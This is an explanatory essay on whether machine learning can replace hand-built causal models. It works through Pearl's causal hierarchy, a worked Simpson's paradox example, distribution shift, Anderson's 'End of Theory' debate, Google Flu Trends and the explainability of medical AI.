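# Can machine learning replace hand-built causal models in science and engineering?

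## What separates a model that predicts from a model that explains causes?

For most of the history of science, people wrote models of how systems behave by hand, from theory and experiment. Examples include equations of motion for planets, networks of reactions for cells, and supply and demand for economies. In machine learning, a computer program adjusts a large number of numerical settings until its output matches recorded examples, and nobody writes down how the system works. Such programs now forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins, sometimes more accurately than hand-built models do. Whether they can replace hand-built models depends on what people want to know, because a model can be excellent at predicting what will happen if everyone carries on as before and badly wrong about what will happen if someone changes something.

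### Two ways to build a model

A mechanistic model, or hand-built causal model, has parts that stand for causes in the system. Take a ball that falls from a tower. Gravity pulls it down, and the air pushes back harder as the ball speeds up. Let m be the ball's mass, v its speed, g the strength of gravity, and k a number that depends on the ball's size and shape and on the density of the air. Then

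m · dv/dt = m · g − k · v²

The left side is mass times the rate at which the speed changes, and the right side is the sum of the forces. To predict the fall, a program starts from v = 0, calculates the change in speed over the next hundredth of a second, adds it to the current speed, and repeats until the ball lands. A physics-based weather model works on the same principle, with equations for wind, pressure, heat and moisture in many boxes of air.

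Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call sets of such equations the gold standard for modelling nature, because people can use them to predict and understand a system and to reason about interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside the system, rather than only observing its value. Each term in the ball's equation corresponds to something a person could change. Pumping the air out of the tower makes k zero, and moving the tower to the Moon makes g smaller. But somebody has to find the equations. Schölkopf and colleagues also warn that equations can track a system's course correctly while missing the mechanisms behind it, in which case they don't show what an intervention would do.

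Now suppose nobody knows the equation, but someone has recorded the height and fall time of 10,000 drops. A learned model is a flexible formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each recorded height, the formula gives a time, and a "loss" measures the error, commonly by squaring it. Training searches for the parameter values that minimise the average loss over these examples. *M13*, a unit of a Dalhousie University machine-learning course, distinguishes this average from the expected loss on future cases, which is what people care about. A formula with enough parameters can reproduce its examples, measurement errors included, and still do badly on the next drop. This is called overfitting. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) describes the usual guard against it, which is to hold some examples back from training and measure the loss on those.

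Most of machine learning relies on this split between training and test data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how loosely researchers apply it. Statisticians advise locking the test examples away, while machine-learning researchers publish them for anyone to reuse. Even so, the ranking of image-recognition models held up well from one dataset to another, although their accuracy figures did not.

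Even a careful held-out test can't show whether a model will work under conditions missing from its data. The held-out drops come from the same tower as the others, so they share the training distribution, meaning the range and mixture of conditions from which the data came. For a height of 20 metres, the fitted formula predicts a fall of about two seconds, and the test will confirm it. On the Moon the ball takes about five seconds, but the formula still predicts two because gravity never varied in the records and isn't one of the inputs.

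Good prediction does not require true equations, either. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes explanatory modelling, which uses data to test a causal hypothesis, from predictive modelling, which uses data to forecast new observations. With squared loss, the expected error of a forecast splits into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the scatter that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form. Variance is the error from estimating parameters with a limited sample, because a different sample would give different estimates. Someone testing a theory wants to eliminate bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and may accept some bias to reduce variance. If a heavy ball is dropped from a short tower and three hand-timed drops are the only evidence about k, the true equation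 with a poor estimate of k can predict fall times less accurately than a false equation that ignores air resistance. So a model can predict better than another without having the causes right.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, sorts questions about a system into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining.

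Seeing concerns what one fact indicates about another. It is written P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to be x. Someone who sees a street full of open umbrellas can conclude that it is probably raining. Doing concerns P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that closing the umbrellas does not stop the rain. Imagining concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a given case had something been different. In Park and Lee's table, whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing. Whether the aspirin stopped the headache is a question about imagining, because it compares what happened with what would have happened that evening without the pill.

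In a causal model, each variable has its own mechanism, a rule that determines its value from its causes. An intervention, written do(X = x), deletes the rule for X, sets X to the constant x, and leaves every other rule unchanged. For example, if X is whether a hospital patient receives a drug, the rule for X is the doctors' judgement. An intervention overrides that judgement without changing who the patients are or how their bodies work.

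### One drug, two pairs of death rates

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form. Its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | With the drug | Deaths | Without the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 4 (4%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 164 (32.8%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

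Of the patients who took the drug, 32.8% died, compared with 14% of those who didn't. These are the right rates for predicting who will die. A manager planning intensive-care beds who knows only which patients take the drug should expect about a third of those patients to die. A model trained with the drug as its only input would produce the same rates, and a test on held-out patients would confirm them because doctors still prescribe the drug in the same way.

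For the question "should we treat?" they are the wrong numbers. The drug cuts deaths by a fifth among the mild cases and by a fifth among the severe ones. Its users die more often because four in five of them were severely ill to begin with. Severity here is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause (the drug) and the supposed effect (death), and so makes them move together. To take its influence out, weight each death rate by how common that severity is among all patients, which is one half:

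P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.22

P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.275

The observed 32.8% is an average of the same two death rates, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 that resulted from the doctors' choices. If everyone received the drug, 220 patients would die, compared with 275 if no one did and 234 under the doctors' actual policy. An administrator who judged the drug by the observed death rates and withdrew it would cause 41 more deaths than the doctors' policy.

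Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, Bonovas and Piovani (2023) attribute it to an overlooked confounder that is distributed unequally between the groups. The paradox appears in the real kidney-stone data in *Causal Confirmation Measures*, where treatment A succeeded in 78% of cases and treatment B in 83%, even though A had the higher success rate for both small and large stones.

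The correction works for the imaginary hospital only if, among equally severe patients, the doctors' choices had nothing to do with who was likely to die. Real records seldom meet that condition. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, took a model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke, refitted it to 453,451 people, and then did what they believe many clinicians do: change one input and read off the new risk. Switching a patient's entry for blood-pressure medication from "no" to "yes", with the blood pressure itself unchanged, multiplied the predicted risk by 1.41. In published trials the factor was 0.73, a fall of about a quarter. Doctors prescribe these pills to people at high risk, so in the records taking them is a sign of high risk. Lin and colleagues also reweighted the patients to correct for the recorded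 confounders and still got 1.16, with a wide margin of error, which they attributed to confounding that the correction had missed. For giving up smoking, changing one input came much closer, with 0.63 against a published 0.73. A doctor could not have told from the model's accuracy alone which of the two answers to trust.

Adjusting for every variable in the database does not solve the problem. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019), in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right*, give the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant deaths. Birthweight is correlated with both, as a confounder would be, but smoking affects birthweight. Adjusting for birthweight makes smoking appear to protect small babies. Somebody has to know which variables are confounders and which are consequences, and mathematicians have proved that observations alone almost never settle this.

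Even the correct figures, 22% and 27.5%, don't answer questions at Pearl's third level, which ask what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Of every 100 severe patients, 50 die without the drug and 40 with it. Those numbers fit a drug that saves 10 and harms nobody, but they also fit one that saves 50 and kills 40 others who would have lived. No patient can both take a drug and go without it, so, as *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) explains, researchers have to infer individual responses from whole populations, and the inference often yields only a range. In a worked example in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), one trial result is compatible with a treatment that helps between 28% and 49% of patients and harms between none and 21%. That range can be too wide for a doctor who counts harm more heavily than benefit to decide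 whether to treat.

### New cases, extreme cases and broken correlations

People who use a fitted model may meet three situations, and success in one is little evidence about the others.

The mildest demand on a model is to predict new cases from the same conditions, such as next month's patients with the same doctors. Held-out tests measure how well it does this, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that, under suitable assumptions, enough data are provably sufficient for such predictions.

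A model may also face conditions more extreme than any on record, such as patients sicker than any the hospital has admitted. These conditions are out of distribution, meaning the training data does not cover them. The formula still returns a number, but no training example constrains it.

In the third situation, an intervention breaks a correlation. The hospital decides to give the drug to everyone. The records already contain mild and severe cases with and without the drug, so no individual patient is of a new kind. But treatment is no longer linked to severity, and the 32.8% depended on that link. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) observe in *From algorithms to action* that predictions of patients' outcomes rest on the unstated assumption that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before.

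Kraus (2026), in *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, shows the effect of a broken correlation in a simulation, where the true causes are known. The simulated plate softens with heat and with moisture. In ordinary weather warm air is dry, and in the training data the two variables had a correlation of −0.998. Models fitted to those data reproduced a climate within their training range with an error of 3.6%. In a hot and humid climate the average error was 16.9% and the worst 41.5%, because the fitted models mixed up some of the effects of temperature and moisture. Kraus then supplied data from simulated climate chambers, which set heat and moisture separately, and the error stayed within 3.2%. All of these models had the balance laws of mechanics built in, so a partly hand-built model can make this mistake too.

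Data from real ships show the same gap. Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026), in *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, compared learned models with the standard engineering calculation of ships' fuel use, in which engine power rises with the cube of speed. They tested the models on a year held out from training, then on held-out extremes of ship size, distance and speed, and finally on an imposed change in every ship's speed. For the held-out year, the learned models came within a few percent of the total fuel use shipowners reported, while the engineering calculation overestimated the total by 6.5% for bulk carriers and 13.9% for container ships.

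The result reversed when the models were used to predict the effect of an imposed change in speed. Under the cube law, a ship that sails 10% slower needs 27% less power and burns about 19% less fuel over the longer voyage. In the learned models, fuel use hardly changed with speed. For bulk carriers, slowing down was profitable according to the engineering calculation but lost money according to the learned models. Extrapolation to unfamiliar conditions accounted for only a modest part of the learned models' weak response. The cube law is an imperfect benchmark, however, because it is engineering theory and no fleet had slowed down as an experiment. Earlier work on a few tankers, which Kasahara and colleagues cite, found a weaker response to speed than the cube law predicts at the speeds ships usually sail.

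### Effects without mechanisms

"Explaining causes" covers both knowing what effect an intervention has and knowing the mechanism behind it, and the first doesn't require the second. We could work out that giving everyone the drug would reduce deaths from 27.5% to 22% without knowing what it does inside the body. A randomised experiment measures such an effect directly by assigning the treatment by chance, so that confounders balance out on average. Hernán and colleagues note that this works even when the mechanism is unknown.

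A mechanism becomes valuable when someone proposes an action that nobody has tried. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a barometer, which helps to forecast the weather without producing it. That may be enough for a forecaster who can check the readings against the next day's weather. A novel intervention has no record to check against, so the case for believing a model's output has to rest on the mechanism. A trial of one drug at one dose doesn't show what a double dose would do, but the equation for a falling ball can predict how long the fall would take on the Moon before anyone has gone there.

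Learned models can also predict the effects of actions, provided that their data record the results of actions. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a program that teaches itself Go. It plays as many games as it needs and records what follows from each move, under rules that completely determine the outcome, so it can predict the result of a move it did not make. They add that most health and social scientists study systems whose rules are only partly known, and where even a single experiment may be impossible.

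## Why would anyone expect data to make theory unnecessary?

People who don't know the rules of a system can try to collect so much data about it that they no longer need the rules. *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) is the best-known and most extreme statement of this idea: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." Chris Anderson was then editor-in-chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, and his example was Google, which stored data by the petabyte (a million gigabytes).

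### Anderson's argument

The essay is loosely written, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Every model is wrong. Newton's laws fail for atoms, quantum mechanics is probably a caricature too, and physicists can't afford the experiments that would test their newest theories. In biology, the dominant and recessive genes of school lessons turned out to be an even cruder simplification.
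2. Scientists put up with wrong models because, until recently, nothing else could explain the world even imperfectly.
3. Google does without models. It ranks web pages by the statistics of incoming links, translates without knowing the languages, and matches advertisements to pages with no theory of advertising or culture.
4. The same approach works in science. The biologist Craig Venter sequenced DNA from the ocean and the air in bulk, and discovered thousands of unknown species by looking for sequences unlike any in the database.
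5. Therefore, at the scale of petabytes, correlation is enough and scientists can stop looking for models.

Anderson opens with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong "but some are useful", and a useful model is worth keeping even if it is wrong. Google's success is weaker evidence than he suggests, because in search, translation and advertising, tomorrow's cases look much like today's, and users soon show whether a result was any good. A method can do well under those conditions and still give a hospital the wrong advice about a drug. Anderson concedes that Venter can say almost nothing about what the new species look like or how they live. Even inferring an unknown species from an unfamiliar DNA sequence relies on a theory of how DNA differs between species.

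Anderson quoted Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig, in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, denies having said it, calls it silly, and reports that Anderson later told him "I was going for a reaction". Norvig's point was that if a model is going to be wrong anyway, a computer may as well learn one quickly from data instead of a person deriving it laboriously. The result is still a model and still needs assumptions. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 flips, a forecast of 51.3% for the next flip assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect the coin. A spelling corrector learned from data relies on the assumption, among others, that small typing errors are more common than large ones. Pereira (2008), in a blog post also titled *The End of Theory*, made the same objection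 more bluntly, writing that without constraints in the underlying statistical models, the patterns would be coincidences. A learned model can therefore do without a theory of the particular system, such as how a disease kills, but it still needs general assumptions about how data behave.

### Stronger versions of the claim

Seven years before Anderson, Leo Breiman made a more careful case to statisticians in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman, who had worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining the University of California, Berkeley, described two cultures in his field. By his estimate, 98% of statisticians assumed their data came from a particular kind of random process, commonly a weighted sum of the input variables plus noise. They estimated the weights and interpreted them as facts about the world. The other 2% treated the process as unknown, looked for any algorithm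 that predicted well, and judged it by its accuracy on held-out data.

Breiman complained that most statisticians' conclusions were about their models, and applied to nature only if the models resembled it. The usual checks seldom revealed whether they did. In his simulation with seven input variables, standard tests didn't reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Several models could also fit equally well but lead to different conclusions. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas typically come within 1% of the smallest error while differing in which variables appear important.

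Leo Breiman advised building an accurate model first and then trying to understand it. He tested this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients. Predicting that every patient would survive was wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method among statisticians, was wrong 17.4% of the time. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown on randomly varied versions of the data, was wrong 12.3% of the time. The forest also singled out two variables that the regression had not ranked among its most important.

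This is good evidence that people can learn something about their data from an accurate black box, but the black box doesn't identify causes. The two variables were so closely correlated that either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and nothing in the method could show which of them, if either, a doctor should try to change. The word "cause" appears in Breiman's paper only in passing, in descriptions of consulting projects, although Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, recalls noticing that it did not explicitly appear. Breiman doesn't ask what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. He was criticizing formulas that statisticians liked partly for their convenient mathematics, not mechanistic models, and he wrote that he was "not against data models per se".

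*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) made the case for relying on data in language processing, though Norvig and Pereira had both publicly rejected Anderson's essay. Halevy and colleagues note that an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, so nobody should expect language to obey a formula as short as F = ma. Simple models trained on huge amounts of text did better than elaborate models trained on less. But they made this claim about problems that "involve interacting with humans", where people already perform the task and leave large amounts of data behind. Translators, for example, have left many translated documents, but there is no such record of what an untested drug does.

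Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), extended the point to the whole of artificial intelligence in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation, above all search and learning, had repeatedly beaten programs into which researchers had built their own understanding. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton was giving advice on building capable programs, and didn't claim that science can do without explanations. In chess and Go, computation replaced human strategy, but the programs still relied on the rules of the game, a perfect causal model that they applied millions of times as they searched ahead.

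### Replies to Anderson

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, answered Anderson in *The End of Theory?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Suppose that people who eat more spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle, but it may also be that people in poor health have weak muscles and dislike spinach. If spinach happens to harm them, advising them to eat more of it would do damage. Felten concludes that anyone who wants to act on a correlation, or even decide what to ask next, needs models and experiments. This reply holds up well, since records of a million patients from the imaginary hospital would only have made its misleading death rates more precise. Felten also used Anderson's physics example against him, arguing that if physicists went astray for lack of data, more data would make their theories more useful.

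In *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), the physicist Sean Carroll defends theory as the purpose of science. He compares Johannes Kepler, who found three simple regularities in the recorded motions of the planets, with Isaac Newton, whose laws of motion and gravity implied all three and much else. Carroll writes that with Newton, people could claim to understand what was going on. This answer to Anderson is partly a statement of values, because someone who wants only the dates of eclipses can manage without understanding. Calude and Longo (2016) point out in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that by about 1200 some astronomers were already predicting solar eclipses reliably from past regularities. Carroll's comparison is more persuasive as an argument that a theory can cover a wide range of cases. In the eighteenth century Alexis Clairaut used Newton's equations to derive the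 orbit of Halley's comet and its delays, and engineers later applied the same equations to spacecraft before any had flown. Carroll also accepts that some messy data may have no simple model behind them, which brings him fairly close to Halevy and colleagues.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of biology, asked in *EMBO Reports* in 2009 whether people who stop looking for models and hypotheses are still doing science. In his view, science has to explain patterns as well as find them. *Defining the Scientific method*, a 2009 *Nature Methods* editorial on the dispute, asked whether correlations without functional models amount to science and gave "a qualified no", while noting that not everyone would agree. On its own, this objection is about what the word "science" means. People would use a program that forecast floods better than any theory, whatever philosophers called it. The objection matters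 in practice only where an explanation lets people do something that a prediction doesn't, as with Felten's spinach.

### How many correlations mean nothing?

Felten overstated what large datasets can do when he wrote that enough data can eliminate the possibility that a correlation arose by chance. That is true of a single pair of variables, but Anderson proposed to search all pairs.

Suppose a database contains 1,000 columns of random numbers that have nothing to do with one another. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Researchers often call a correlation significant if unrelated variables would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. By that standard,

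499,500 × 0.05 ≈ 25,000

pairs will look related, all of them by accident. More rows of data don't reduce this number, because the standard demands weaker correlations as the data grow. With 100 cases a correlation has to exceed about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 10,000 cases, 0.02 is enough.

The result is different if a researcher sets a fixed cutoff for strength and reports every correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3. With 100 cases, an unrelated pair of variables passes this cutoff by chance about 0.24% of the time.

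| Unrelated variables | Cases | Pairs | Expected chance correlations beyond 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 499,500 | about 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 49,995,000 | about 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | practically none |

"Big data" can mean more cases, which remove accidental correlations, or more variables, which create them. *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* warns that the ratio of false to true correlations rises very quickly as datasets grow, and that people have difficulty telling them apart without a reliable theory. Fresh data is enough to weed out the accidental ones, though. If a researcher tests the 25,000 accidental pairs on new cases by the same 5% standard, about 1,250 pass, and after another round about 60 remain. A correlation produced by a confounder passes every round, because the variables really are correlated.

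Calude and Longo go further and argue that any large enough database must contain regularities, whatever the data are about. For example, the string 01100110 has no three equal digits at equally spaced positions, but adding a 0 puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine zeros and ones contain such a pattern, including those that come from coin tosses. Similarly, any group of six people includes at least three who have all met one another or at least three who are all strangers. Theorems by Bartel van der Waerden and Frank Ramsey extend these results to patterns of any chosen size, provided that the database is large enough.

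Calude and Longo then define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and ask how common such databases are. A string with structure has a shorter description, which is how programs compress files. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so most long strings have no short description. The chance that a random string of 2,048 digits will shrink by 13.6%, the average for the best compression programs, is less than 1 in 10⁸². Most large databases are therefore random. Because even these must contain regularities, they conclude that most correlations are spurious.

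The theorems are sound, but the conclusion has little bearing on actual databases. The guaranteed patterns are too small for any analyst to mistake for a law of nature. A binary string needs 1,132 digits before six equal, evenly spaced digits become certain. The claim about "most databases" also depends on counting every possible string as equally likely. Weather records and X-ray images are not random, and they compress well because the atmosphere and the body have structure.

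Their other argument is that predicting from similar past events fails when there are many variables, because the past takes too long to recur. If 100 numbered balls start in one urn, and every second one picked at random moves between that urn and another, all of them will be back in the first urn after 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average, or about 3 trillion times the age of the universe. They give weather forecasting as an example of the difficulty. The argument rules out forecasting by finding an identical day in the archive, but a model can still learn from many partly similar days, and learned models now forecast the weather very well.

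### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was a public test of the idea. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures typically come out about two weeks late. Google estimated the same share almost immediately from what people typed into its search engine. The developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept the 45 terms that matched best. They reported in *Nature* in 2009 that, for weeks not used in the fitting, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions.

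Google Flu Trends' developers had also removed some search terms by hand. Searches about high-school basketball tracked the flu closely because both seasons fall in winter. Such a term passes a held-out test in any ordinary year. The original version had partly been detecting winter, and it completely missed A/H1N1, a new strain of influenza that spread outside the usual season in 2009.

Google revised the system that year, and the new version later erred in the other direction. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figure.

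Google's changes to its search engine are a likelier cause of the overestimates than the common explanation, which was that alarming news about the flu had led healthy people to search for it. The 2009 version had coped with earlier media panics, and one bad season of news can't account for two years of overestimates. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and by February 2012 it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes would encourage healthy people to make flu-related searches. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from the flu, rose and fell with the errors. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its 45 terms and outsiders couldn't rebuild the system. If this explanation is right, Google's engineers had intervened in the behaviour that the model learned from,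 for reasons unrelated to the flu, and the old link between searches and illness no longer held.

The errors were also easy to reduce, because one week's error helped to predict the next week's and the errors varied with the time of year. A simple projection from the CDC's own late reports, adjusted for the season, had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu than Google did. Combining the search data, the late reports and Google's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.232.

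Critics of Anderson often cite this case, but it is weak evidence for mechanistic models. The projection that beat Google's contained no account of how influenza spreads. It was more accurate because it used CDC reports, which were designed to measure illness, while Google's logs recorded whatever people typed into a changing product. After analysing the failure, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) wrote in a reply to fellow researchers, titled *Twitter*, that the problems are not inherent to big data. Combining the two sources improved accuracy, which supports their view because it shows that the searches contained information the official figures lacked.

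### The claim after the 2024 Nobel prizes

Few people now defend Anderson's conclusion outright. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes a "theory-free ideal" that researchers rarely support explicitly but reveal in how they talk about their methods, and that hides the theory they had to put into those methods.

The 2024 Nobel prizes revived the debate. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the chemistry prize, the last two for predicting the shapes of proteins. In *A new kind of science*, Hansen and Succi (2026) ask whether science is turning from a search for causes into a search for correlations. In the earlier *Big data*, Succi and Coveney (2019) likened Anderson's position to Archimedes' claim that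 he could move the world if he had a fulcrum.

Hansen and Succi, both physicists, describe the change with a ratio:

f = D / P

The ratio f is the number of data points a model fits, D, divided by the number of adjustable parameters it needs to fit them, P. Newton's law of gravitation has a single parameter, and experiments with apples, billiard balls or the Moon all give the same value for it, so f is enormous. Some physicists find the Standard Model of particle physics ugly because it has 19 parameters. Large language models may have hundreds of billions, and Hansen and Succi put their f below 1. Such models often work, although by the traditional rule they should overfit. Hansen and Succi's explanation is that most combinations of a very large number of variables never occur, and that training can find the small region containing the ones that matter. They report that language models with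 nearly a trillion parameters find solutions in spaces of only about 40 dimensions.

The ratio measures how compactly a model summarises data, and a compact model can still get the causes wrong. The hospital's misleading death rates, for example, summarise 1,000 patients in two numbers, which gives a fairly high f of 500. Newton's high ratio is impressive because the same number that works for apples also works for the Moon.

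Hansen and Succi concede that learned models capture complexity that no theory or simulation can reach, but they object to the larger claims. The protein program, for instance, predicts the folded shape but not how the protein folds. If correlation really had won, they argue, the choice would be between control and insight, because a few companies would run the programs while everyone else lost the ability to work problems out. They have found that writing code for a problem often exposes gaps in their own understanding. For example, the first version of their theory of how two fluids flow together through porous material, which rested on theory alone, left out a crucial quantity. They discovered the omission only through computation and had to replace the theory. They recommend combining simulations based on physical insight with machine learning that searches spaces too large for people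 to explore.

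## When is it reasonable to act on a prediction nobody can explain?

People often have to act before anyone understands the system they are acting on. Some of their decisions need only an accurate forecast, and for those a learned model with no theory behind it may be enough. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) makes this case to economists and argues that they had neglected such decisions in favour of causal questions.

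### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine two people who care about rain. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second only needs to know how likely rain is. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome that nobody knows yet, and π the payoff, meaning what the decision-maker gains or loses from the combination of the two. Changing X changes the payoff by

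dπ/dX = (∂π/∂X)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. The "(Y)" means that its size depends on the outcome, so calculating it requires a prediction. The second term is the indirect effect, which is how much the decision changes the outcome multiplied by how much the outcome changes the payoff. Calculating it requires causal knowledge, because ∂Y/∂X is the effect of an intervention.

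Suppose that getting soaked is as bad for a commuter as losing $10, and carrying an umbrella is as bad as losing $2. If the chance of rain is Y, taking the umbrella avoids an average loss of 10 × Y dollars, so its direct effect is 10 × Y − 2. On average, the commuter gains $1 by taking it when the chance of rain is 30% and loses $1 when the chance is 10%. The indirect effect is zero because umbrellas don't influence rain. The forecast can come from physics, a learned model or any other source, provided that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

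Now suppose that rain this week would be worth $1,000 to a farmer, and that the dancers charge $50. The direct effect of hiring them is a loss of $50 whatever the weather. (Kleinberg and colleagues treat the dance as free, so their direct effect is zero.) Any gain depends on whether the dance changes the chance of rain. Village records show rain in 60% of the weeks with a dance and 40% of the weeks without one. A farmer who mistakes that difference for a causal effect expects to gain 0.2 × 1,000 − 50 = $150. But the dancers tend to perform when clouds are already gathering, and the dance has no effect on rain, so hiring them loses the farmer $50. A better rain forecast would not help, because the farmer loses the $50 whether or not it rains.

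Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so it benefits only patients who live long enough to enjoy the new joint. They called an operation futile if the patient died between one and twelve months afterwards, excluding deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. Using data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, they fitted a model with 3,305 variables to 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4.2% of all patients had futile operations, compared with 43.5% of the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest.

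They then simulated reassigning the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients with ordinary risk who had not had surgery. This would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. But the model's predictions for individuals are far from certain. About three quarters of the riskiest tenth survived the year, so the policy would make some 38,000 people wait for an operation they would have lived to benefit from.

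The simulation also relies on causal assumptions, including that surgery doesn't affect survival after the first month and that the riskiest patients don't gain more from a new joint than others do while they are alive. Kleinberg and colleagues found some support for the second assumption in the records, where physical therapy, joint injections and doctor's visits for joint pain varied little with predicted risk. So a decision is a pure prediction problem only if someone already knows enough about causes to set the indirect effect to zero.

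Judges deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial must predict whether that person will commit a crime if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that a learned model could reduce crime, including violent crime, while also reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They add that such gains depend on stating exactly which outcomes count and on estimating what would have happened under other decisions. The second is difficult because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

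### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs to challenge the demand that doctors avoid diagnostic programs whose results nobody can explain.

London argues that structural engineers can explain their decisions because they know most of the causes that matter to a bridge. Medical knowledge is much less complete, and plausible theories of disease have often been wrong. For years surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. Careful tests of whether a treatment works are therefore often more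 reliable than theories about why it should. A less accurate diagnostic test also misses more disease, or sends more healthy people for procedures they don't need. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models, without evidence of some compensating benefit, is a "lethal prejudice".

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises doctors against straightforward uses of unexplainable systems, but presents the argument as the best objection to its own position. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

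Blackman and Veerapen review the argument that a drug's effect usually carries over from a trial to other hospitals, while a learned model's accuracy may not. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. They answer that this is a problem with the training data and the testing, and that an explanation doesn't guarantee that a program will work elsewhere. The Thai case supports them, since explaining the program's reasoning would not have improved the lighting.

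Another reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors went into the decision, and may hesitate if the patient belongs to a group that was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen point out that a doctor can compare a patient with a program's training data in the same way. This works only if the developers publish a description of those data.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* compares learned models with X-ray machines instead of drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate those machines, because somebody has to understand how they can fail. But explanations can also mislead, and *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that they can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Fairness is a separate concern that greater accuracy doesn't remove. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that patients are owed explanations when a program helps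 decide who receives scarce medical resources.

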